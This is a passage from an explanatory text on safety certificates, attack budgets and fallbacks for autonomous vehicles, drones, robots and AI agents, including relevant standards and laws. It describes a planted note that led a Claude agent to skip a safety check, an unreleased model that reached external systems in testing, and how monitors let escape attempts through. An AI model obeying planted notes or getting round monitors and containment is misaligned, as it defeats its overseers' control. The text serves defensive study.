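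A budget calculated from a model fitted to data can be too high. In one test, a fitted model with an error of 0.14% gave a budget of 3 when the correct answer was 1. The exact calculation tests whether a change of state is completely invisible on the remaining channels. A tiny model error can make an invisible change seem slightly visible, so the calculation counts it as detectable even though real noise would hide it. A certificate should therefore state the minimum signal that every relevant change must produce, and the checker should compare that minimum with the noise. With a minimum of 0.001, the fitted model gave the correct budget of 1.

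### Staying safe in every plausible state

If the measurements leave several states possible, the monitor can require an action that is safe in all of them. With readings of 40 m and 10 m, it would act as though the obstacle were at 10 m. With readings of 40 m and 35 m, it could let the car continue despite the disagreement, because either distance is enough to stop.

Al-Eryani's monitor of this type switched to the backup controller at step 13 during the attack on two channels, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit. The monitor had to project each possible state forward to the present before deciding whether to switch, because a version that used the states from the beginning of its measurement window switched too late.

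Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested the idea on a drone. The drone has eight measurements, two each of its position and velocity along two axes, and the attacker may corrupt any one. This doesn't meet the 2q condition, because removing both position readings for one axis leaves that position unknown. At each step, the filter

1. leaves out one measurement at a time, which gives eight combinations;
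2. discards a combination if the remaining measurements disagree by more than noise could explain;
3. calculates a plausible state, with an error range, for each combination that is left;
4. finds the command closest to the intended one that satisfies the barrier condition for all the plausible states.

The drone had to stay inside a square. In the flight tests, Tan and colleagues tampered with one position signal by replacing it with a constant, adding noise, scaling it down, or shifting it by half the distance from the centre to the edge. An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square in every case except added noise. After they switched on the secure filter, the drone returned and continued its route.

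These flights are better evidence of recovery than of prevention, because the researchers switched on the secure filter only after the attack had begun. The second set of signals was also a software copy of the first. Two real sensors would drift apart slightly even without an attack, which makes a false reading harder to recognise. Tan and colleagues list tests with independent sensors and physical attacks as future work.

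The theorem assumes that step 4 always finds a command, but it may not. If an aeroplane is heading for a tower, one plausible position may require a left turn and another a right turn, so no command is safe for both. When the drone's filter finds no command, it commands zero velocity. That is probably sensible inside a geofence, but a certificate would have to show that the drone always has enough room to slow down when this happens.

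Other methods make stronger assumptions about the sensors. Tan and colleagues describe a secondary controller that needs some sensors nobody can attack, and a barrier-function method that divides the sensors into groups and checks each group for faults. Such assumptions don't hold against an attacker who may choose any sensor, though they can be reasonable for a sealed device.

The simplest method is a larger margin. If the distance may be wrong by 1 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the car that needs 26.25 m to stop has to assume a speed of 15.5 m/s and add a metre, which brings the total to about 28.8 m. This margin covers errors within those limits, but it gives almost no protection if an adversary can make the sensor report any value.

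### Evidence the agent can't influence

Al-Eryani points out that a monitor that reads only the agents' messages has an attack budget of zero, because everything it reads may be false. The preprint tests a scheme in which five agents earn trust by agreeing with one another. When the measurements were corrupted, all the agents honestly reported what they inferred from them, and no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 while the load went far beyond its limit. The scheme worked well against an agent that was simply wrong, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

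*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), also a single-author preprint, studies the same problem in a simulated power grid. An agent asks to let solar plants feed more electricity into the grid, and a gate checks whether any voltage would rise more than 5% above its nominal value. The agent and the gate both use an estimate based partly on data from the solar plants. If an attacker falsifies that data, the resulting false estimate leads the agent to make an unsafe request and the gate to approve it.

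Xia's remedy is to read a few customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel. The new gate adds the predicted rise to the measured voltage and compares the result with the limit. Suppose the false estimate is 103% of the nominal voltage and the request would add 1.2 percentage points. The old gate calculates 104.2% and approves the request. If the meter reads 104.1%, the new gate calculates 105.3% and refuses it.

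Under attack, the old gate approved 95% of unsafe requests despite its standard test for bad data, while the new one approved 3.1%. The new gate also refused 22% of safe requests when there was no attack. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so that share would presumably be lower in ordinary operation. Asking the solar plants for their data again hardly helped, because the attacker could send the same false data again.

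How the gate used the meters also mattered. When Xia fed the same readings into the general estimate, they were combined with the false data and removed only about 16% of its effect at the metered points. When both methods were tuned to refuse about the same number of safe requests, the estimate-based method approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct comparison.

The 3.1% figure comes from attacks designed to deceive the old gate. Xia then designed attacks for the new gate and found a serious weakness. The gate calculated the expected rise from each plant's reported output, so a plant that falsely reported being near full power seemed to have little left to add. This got 87% of unsafe requests through. Calculating the rise from the operator's own settings stopped this attack, and the best remaining attack got 20% through. A certificate for a gate like this needs tests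 by people who know how the gate works and are trying to defeat it.

Xia also put three versions of the language model Claude in the agent's place. They usually read the meters without being told to, and none of their decisions under the plain attack caused a violation. But a planted note claiming that no check was necessary led one model to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Enforcing the gate on the models' decisions removed seven violations across all the tests and added none.

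The meters help less if the grid's records are wrong. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong one of the three phases, the new gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests, because it relied on those records to choose the meters and predict the rise. For a software agent, the equivalent would be a monitor that checks for a backup itself but looks up the backup's location in a file the agent can edit.

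### Forcing the system to stop

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. If a monitor stops the car whenever either of its two sensors reports an obstacle, it is hard to cause a collision by fooling the sensors, but one false reading is enough to stop the car. With three sensors, the engineers can choose how many must report an obstacle before the car stops.

| Rule | Corrupted sensors needed to hide an obstacle | Corrupted sensors needed to force a stop |
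|---|---|---|
| Stop if any sensor reports one | 3 | 1 |
| Stop if two report one | 2 | 2 |
| Stop if all three report one | 1 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to one more than the number of sensors, so changing the rule strengthens one protection only by weakening the other. Improving both requires more sensors. A certificate should therefore give two attack budgets, one for unsafe behaviour and one for forced stops. Al-Eryani reaches a similar conclusion about the monitor that considers every plausible state. The monitor stays safe, but an attacker who can drive the system to the edge of the permitted region can still trigger the backup controller at will.

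Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated both kinds of harm. They reproduced the known effects of earlier attacks by changing the list of detected objects, rather than by attacking a scanner, and observed how ordinary automatic braking and cruise control responded. On a motorway, no runs with correct data ended in a collision, but 27.3% did when the car ahead temporarily vanished from the data. A cautious fallback, which slowed the car when detections became unstable, reduced this to 9.4%. False obstacles caused no collisions but triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, often leaving too little distance between vehicles.

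Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced the false stops by 63.7%, but it also delays the response to a real obstacle. At ten frames per second, waiting for the third frame takes an extra 0.2 s, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m. The proof of the stopping distance has to include those 3 m.

These percentages apply only when the attack has already worked on the scanner. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle and drone sensors, stresses that deceiving one component often doesn't change how the vehicle moves, because other sensors may outweigh the false data or the effect may not last long enough. Unwanted braking still recurs as an outcome throughout the survey.

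An attacker can also choose where the stop happens. The delivery robot in an earlier section spends about six seconds on a level crossing. If it crosses once in a half-hour trip, a random fault has about a 0.3% chance of stopping it on the tracks, but an attacker can wait until it is there. The formula with AG already requires a safe stop from every reachable state, including those on the crossing. If the engineers left out the crossing because a fault there is unlikely, their certificate does not cover an attacker who causes one there on purpose.

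Repeated stops are a separate problem. If the backup controller keeps control for a minute after each alarm, one false reading per minute will immobilise the robot indefinitely. The certificate remains valid because it guarantees only that the robot can stop. Stopping a whole fleet this way could also overwhelm the staff who are supposed to help. For a software agent, a forced rollback can be worse than a forced stop, because the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

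With readings of 40 m and 10 m, the car can slow to about 8.4 m/s instead of stopping altogether. It can stop within 10 m from that speed, so it can continue while it looks for other evidence. This makes the attack less effective without weakening the proof. An attacker who lowers the false reading to zero can still stop the car, so the operator also needs a safe way to exclude a sensor, such as an inspection by someone who can see the road.

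### Certificates for neural perception

The 2q rule covers an attacker who can change a few channels by any amount. A *robustness certificate* for a neural network usually covers the opposite case, in which every input may change, but only slightly. For a given image and *radius* ε, it gives limits on the network's output that hold if no pixel changes by more than ε.

For a network that merely adds up weighted pixels, the calculation is easy. Suppose it estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a runway from 128 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 1 m. If an attacker can change every pixel by 0.021, the estimate can shift by at most 128 × 0.021, or about 2.7 m. Real networks aren't this simple, so a verifier has to calculate limits that may be wider than necessary. (Such verifiers can have bugs of their own, as an earlier section described.)

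*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses these limits to steer a simulated aircraft along a runway. At each step, the verifier calculates the range of positions and headings the network could output for any image within the radius. The program widens this range by the network's error, then checks whether the intended steering is safe from every state in it. If it isn't, the program chooses the steering whose worst-case outcome is best.

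In their preprint, the images have 8 × 16 pixels, the radius is 0.021, and each step takes about 0.03 seconds on a desktop computer. An attack within that radius drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the protected one stayed on it. This small demonstration doesn't measure the largest network that a verifier can handle, but it gives some idea of how far the method is from handling ordinary camera images, since a high-definition image has about 16,000 times as many pixels. The method also precomputes the safe set on a grid, which is practical here because the state has only three variables.

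The guarantee also assumes that the same steering direction helps from all the uncertain states near the edge of the safe set, which excludes cases like the aeroplane and the tower. The range of possible states must also be small enough, which the program can check only while the aircraft is moving, because the effect of an attack depends on the image.

A robustness certificate doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds its radius. A sticker may change only a small part of the image, but it changes those pixels far more than the radius of 0.021 allows. An object placed in the scene can do the same without anyone touching the camera or the software. To cover these attacks, the certificate would need a different description of what the attacker can change.

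The certificate also doesn't show that the network is accurate. A network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image is robust, since no change to the pixels alters its answer. Rober and colleagues therefore need a separate limit on the network's error for unaltered images, and they assume engineers can determine and verify this limit after training. If the limit comes from images taken in dry weather, it may not hold when the runway is wet. The true state could then lie outside the calculated range even without an attacker.

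## Judging a submitted certificate

Suppose a city's road-safety officer receives a certificate for a delivery robot, with the claim that the robot can always stop safely. The checker accepts it. To decide what this is worth on the city's pavements, the officer has to ask six questions, in this order:

1. Which property does the certificate prove?
2. On which model of the system?
3. Under which assumptions?
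4. What checked it?
5. Until when is it valid?
6. To which version of the system does it apply?

The officer should check the property first, because if it is the wrong one, the other answers don't matter. They should read the formula rather than the title, and look for bad systems that satisfy the formula, such as the robot parked on a railway line.

A simple way to test the model is to check it against recordings of the real robot. If a recording from a steep street shows the robot rolling backwards and the model allows no such step, the model is wrong. A recording that fits the model is weaker evidence, since the dangerous behaviour may not have happened yet.

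The officer should run the checker personally, on a copy of the property and model that the supplier can't alter. Otherwise the supplier may have proved an easier statement. (Checkers have bugs too, so it is worth trying a second one if it exists.)

How long a certificate stays valid depends on what it covers. A verdict on whether an agent can be restored expires at the agent's next call, while a proof about brakes may stay valid until the next service.

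The supplier can tie the certificate to a version by listing a *hash* of each file in the trusted base. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. The list should include the settings, because somebody can raise a robot's speed limit without changing its code. Hardware such as brakes can't be hashed, so the officer needs part numbers and a service record for it.

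### Turning assumptions into measurements

The car in the earlier sections needs 26.25 m to stop from 15 m/s, assuming that its brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² and take hold within 0.5 s. A brake test can support the first assumption. If 300 independent hard stops all reach 6 m/s², the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops in the same conditions would fall short. This doesn't show that the brakes will always reach 6 m/s², and 300 stops on a dry road are almost no evidence about a wet one.

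Testing alone can't show that a system will always behave as its proof assumes. Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers therefore build a margin into the proof's assumptions. If the weakest braking measured in tests was 7 m/s², the proof might assume 6.

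A log of delays can support the second assumption if the reviewer looks at the longest delay instead of the average. A car whose delay averages 0.3 s but occasionally reaches 0.7 s breaks the assumption. The log also has to cover the whole sequence. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard for run-time assurance, requires designers to account for all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

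| Assumption | Test before acceptance | Check in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². | Hard stops with worn tyres, a full load and a wet road | A hard stop at the start of each shift |
| The brakes take hold within 0.5 s. | Timing with the computer fully loaded | The longest delay in each day's log |
| The scanner detects obstacles up to 40 m away. | The smallest relevant obstacle at 40 m, in rain | Readings of landmarks at known distances |
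| Every tool call goes through the monitor. | Attempts to get around it from inside | A comparison with the bank's or database's own log |
| The snapshot works. | A full restore on a spare machine | The same test, repeated on a schedule |

The hard stop at the start of each shift tests how the brakes would perform in an emergency, which ordinary braking is too gentle to show. Some assumptions cannot be tested, such as that an attacker will control at most one sensor, so the reviewer has to examine who could reach each sensor and compare the answer with the attack budget.

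A check that runs during operation must also raise the alarm early. If the system detects weak brakes only when they can no longer deliver 6 m/s², the stop it then triggers may take more room than the proof allows. An alarm at 6.5 m/s² leaves time to take the car off the road.

### What the Safe-ROS proofs establish

Safe-ROS, the architecture for a nuclear inspection robot from an earlier section, is a good case to practise on because Benjumea and colleagues are open about its limits. For the rule that the robot must stop immediately within 5 cm of an obstacle, the formula they verified is

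G(too_close → F stopped),

which here means that whenever the safety program believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. "Immediately" became "eventually" because their model checker can't express time limits, as they acknowledge.

The word "believes" matters even more. The program's only rule is to send a stop signal when it receives "too close" and then record that it has stopped. It does not measure the speed, so the formula would be true of a robot with no brakes.

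A reviewer should also check whether "too close" ever occurs in the model. The published excerpt of the verification environment generates only one observation, "stopped", at random, though the excerpt may leave out others. If the full environment never generates "too close" either, the formula is vacuously true, just as "every press leads to a stop" is true when nobody can press the button.

A second proof covers the program that passes speed commands to the wheels. It shows that after a stop request the program sends only zero speed, and that otherwise it forwards each command unchanged. The proof is about a model written in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, but the robot runs a Python program, and the two may differ in when they let driving resume. The Dafny model resumes only after a message that explicitly cancels the stop, while the Python program, according to its description,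 resumes when no new stop signals arrive. If that description is accurate, losing the connection that carries the stop signals could set the robot moving again.

Benjumea and colleagues assume, without verifying, that the sensor data processing, the software that carries messages between programs, and the operating system work correctly. The safety program also shares its laser scanner and computer with the main controller, so a faulty scanner can mislead both. The researchers describe full separation as a goal.

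The code compares the shortest laser reading with 5 cm, but a scanner measures distances from itself. If the scanner is in the middle of the robot, an obstacle could touch the bumper while the reading is still well above 5 cm. The reviewer therefore needs to know where the scanner is and whether the software corrects for the robot's body.

The code is public and the researchers name the version of Dafny they used, so a reviewer can repeat both proofs. The reviewer still has to trust the tools, because they give a verdict without a separate certificate.

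The researchers also tested the robot in a laboratory by moving obstacles into its path, and it stopped every time. These tests cover the parts that the proofs leave out, but only in the situations tested. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping near a hazard may not be safe, and that the system needs a fuller argument about safe states and recovery. A reviewer could accept the decision rule once the questions about the two models have answers. The reviewer would also need a speed limit, a brake test and a log of delays to accept that the robot stops in time.

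### When the system changes

A change that only removes possible steps, such as a lower speed limit, leaves a certificate valid as long as the fallback actions remain, because the checker has already examined every step that is left. A change that adds steps requires a new check, but not always a new search. The checker can try the old certificate on the new model and report any step that fails. If the toy robot's top speed increases to 4, for example, the condition d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 still passes, but the largest rank rises from 3 to 4, so the robot no longer meets a deadline of three ticks.

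Proofs that use symbols instead of numbers are the easiest to reuse. The formula d = vδ + v²/2a is true for any positive a, so if wear reduces the car's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², nobody has to prove it again. The stopping distance from 15 m/s rises to 30 m, or the operator can keep the old distance by lowering the top speed to 13.8 m/s. Moving the car to a city with 10% slopes has almost the same effect, because gravity reduces braking by about 1 m/s² downhill.

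Retraining the main controller usually leaves the proof valid, and ASTM updated its standard in 2021 to allow such upgrades after the initial certification. But a larger network on a shared computer may delay the backup controller and break the proof's timing assumption. If the retrained network supplies the monitor's measurements, engineers also have to measure its errors again.

For a software agent, the change may happen outside the agent's own system. If a hotel stops refunding cancelled bookings, the agent loses a compensating step even though every hash still matches. A certificate that relies on refunds therefore needs a regular check of the hotel's terms.

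One way to keep track of all this is to write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, preprint) recommends giving these contracts version numbers and revising them whenever the model, its training data or the area of operation changes. If a new scanner meets the old scanner's guarantees about range and delay, the proofs that use those guarantees still apply. The preprint also recommends that a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a guess. A monitor can then treat "unknown" as a reason to stop.

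### New places and unexpected conditions

Some systems have to work in places that nobody has modelled yet. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose certifying a system for specific pairs of use and context, and revising the list of approved pairs as evidence comes in. They compare this with the way the US Food and Drug Administration first approves drugs for limited uses. Testing moves from the laboratory to the real world under close control, then to supervised normal use, and a system can go back a stage.

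In their example, a delivery drone that loses its radio connection has to fall back on landing where it is, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone is more likely to need this fallback in a city than in a suburb.

Suppose the robot is underneath in 1% of such landings, and the regulator accepts one dangerous landing in 10,000 flights. The drone may then lose its connection on at most 1% of flights. If the connection fails on 0.1% of flights in the suburb and 2% in the city, the regulator can approve the suburb but not the city. To apply the same calculation to a third area, somebody only has to measure how often the connection fails there and how often the robot is underneath. Bakirtzis and colleagues also consider changing the design so that the drone comes down only in prepared landing zones on roofs, which keeps it away from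 the robot.

A system can also monitor itself for signs that it has left its certified conditions. In Fisher and colleagues' design, the system has a "self model" of how its parts should behave and a "safety model" of the limits within which its certificate applies. If a scanner should send 20 readings per second but sends only 10, the system can detect the fault, alert its operator, or rely on other sensors. The longer wait between readings can add as much as 0.75 m to the stopping distance of the car at 15 m/s.

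It is often harder to notice when a scanner sends wrong readings at the right rate. The system also can't recertify itself. It can only detect that its certificate may no longer apply and keep the situation from getting worse, so it needs a fallback that still works outside the certified conditions. For instance, a car might slow down if one scanner fails, but it needs a second way to stop if its brakes fail.

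### What standards and laws require

None of the standards and laws below appears to require a machine-checkable proof that a fallback stays available. People also have to translate these standards and laws into formulas. Fisher and colleagues concluded in their 2020 framework that nobody could yet convert written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check, and that most standards contained little about autonomy.

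The ASTM standard, which is still active, comes closest. It was written for drones, and its designers must calculate the *coverage* of their system,

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where each R is the set of states in which one recovery function works and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. For example, if a drone's parachute works from 30 m upwards and its monitor works up to 100 m, the coverage runs from 30 to 100 m. Adding an emergency landing that works below 40 m extends the coverage down to the ground.

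Designers must ensure that the system operates only within this coverage, which is close to requiring that a fallback be available from every reachable state. They may verify this with any "acceptable engineering practices", so a proof would qualify but isn't necessary. The instruction to consider the availability of recovery functions is only a recommendation.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that breaks the claim "the product is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The standard also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. It sets no required performance figures and lets developers choose their own methods. A formal certificate could be the evidence for one claim, and the measurements in the table above could support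 its assumptions.

The United Nations rules on automated driving take a similar approach. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems for the whole life of the vehicle and show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global version as a "safety assurance" approach without explicit performance figures. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A June proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to describe how the vehicle responds to failures, including its fallback and any redundancy.

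One set of rules is a global technical regulation, which each country puts into effect through its own law. The other is a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The UN Regulation isn't in force yet. In its notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

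The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also submit documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

The EU's AI Act covers other "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires the system to resist errors and attacks, including manipulated inputs, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make it robust.

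Article 14's wording includes both "stopped" and "safe", unlike many formulations. But it sets no deadline for stopping and doesn't explicitly require the stop to work from every state. A supplier could probably show compliance with a demonstration and good documentation.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028. Neither article applies directly to cars or aircraft, which have separate approval laws.

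### Safety cases for training runs

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the idea has now reached the companies that train the largest AI models. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases covering containment and monitoring should come before large training runs. Requiring them that early makes sense because a model can affect the outside world before anyone deploys it. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its sandboxing and network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

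The evidence in such a safety case would probably consist of configuration reviews, testers' attempts to break out, and the share of bad actions that a monitor catches. If the monitor catches 99% of them in tests and the model tries 1,000 times during training, about ten attempts get through, and more if the model finds the kind that the monitor misses. A quarantine certificate contains no such rate. If the list of flows is complete and S is closed, no attempt gets out of S, however many the model makes, but if the list omits even one flow, the model may get out on its first attempt.

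A safety case can also cover matters that a checker can't judge, such as whether the boundary protects the right things and whether staff will respond to an alarm at night. But a human reviewer has to find the argument convincing, and a well-written argument can convince people of something false. For containment, a reviewer could ask for both a closed-set certificate based on the running configuration and an argument, supported by break-out tests, that the configuration leaves nothing out. The certificate would need a new check whenever someone changed a firewall rule during the run, which could happen hundreds of times over several months. Rechecking that often is practical for a checker that takes seconds, but not for a committee that has to reread the whole safety case.
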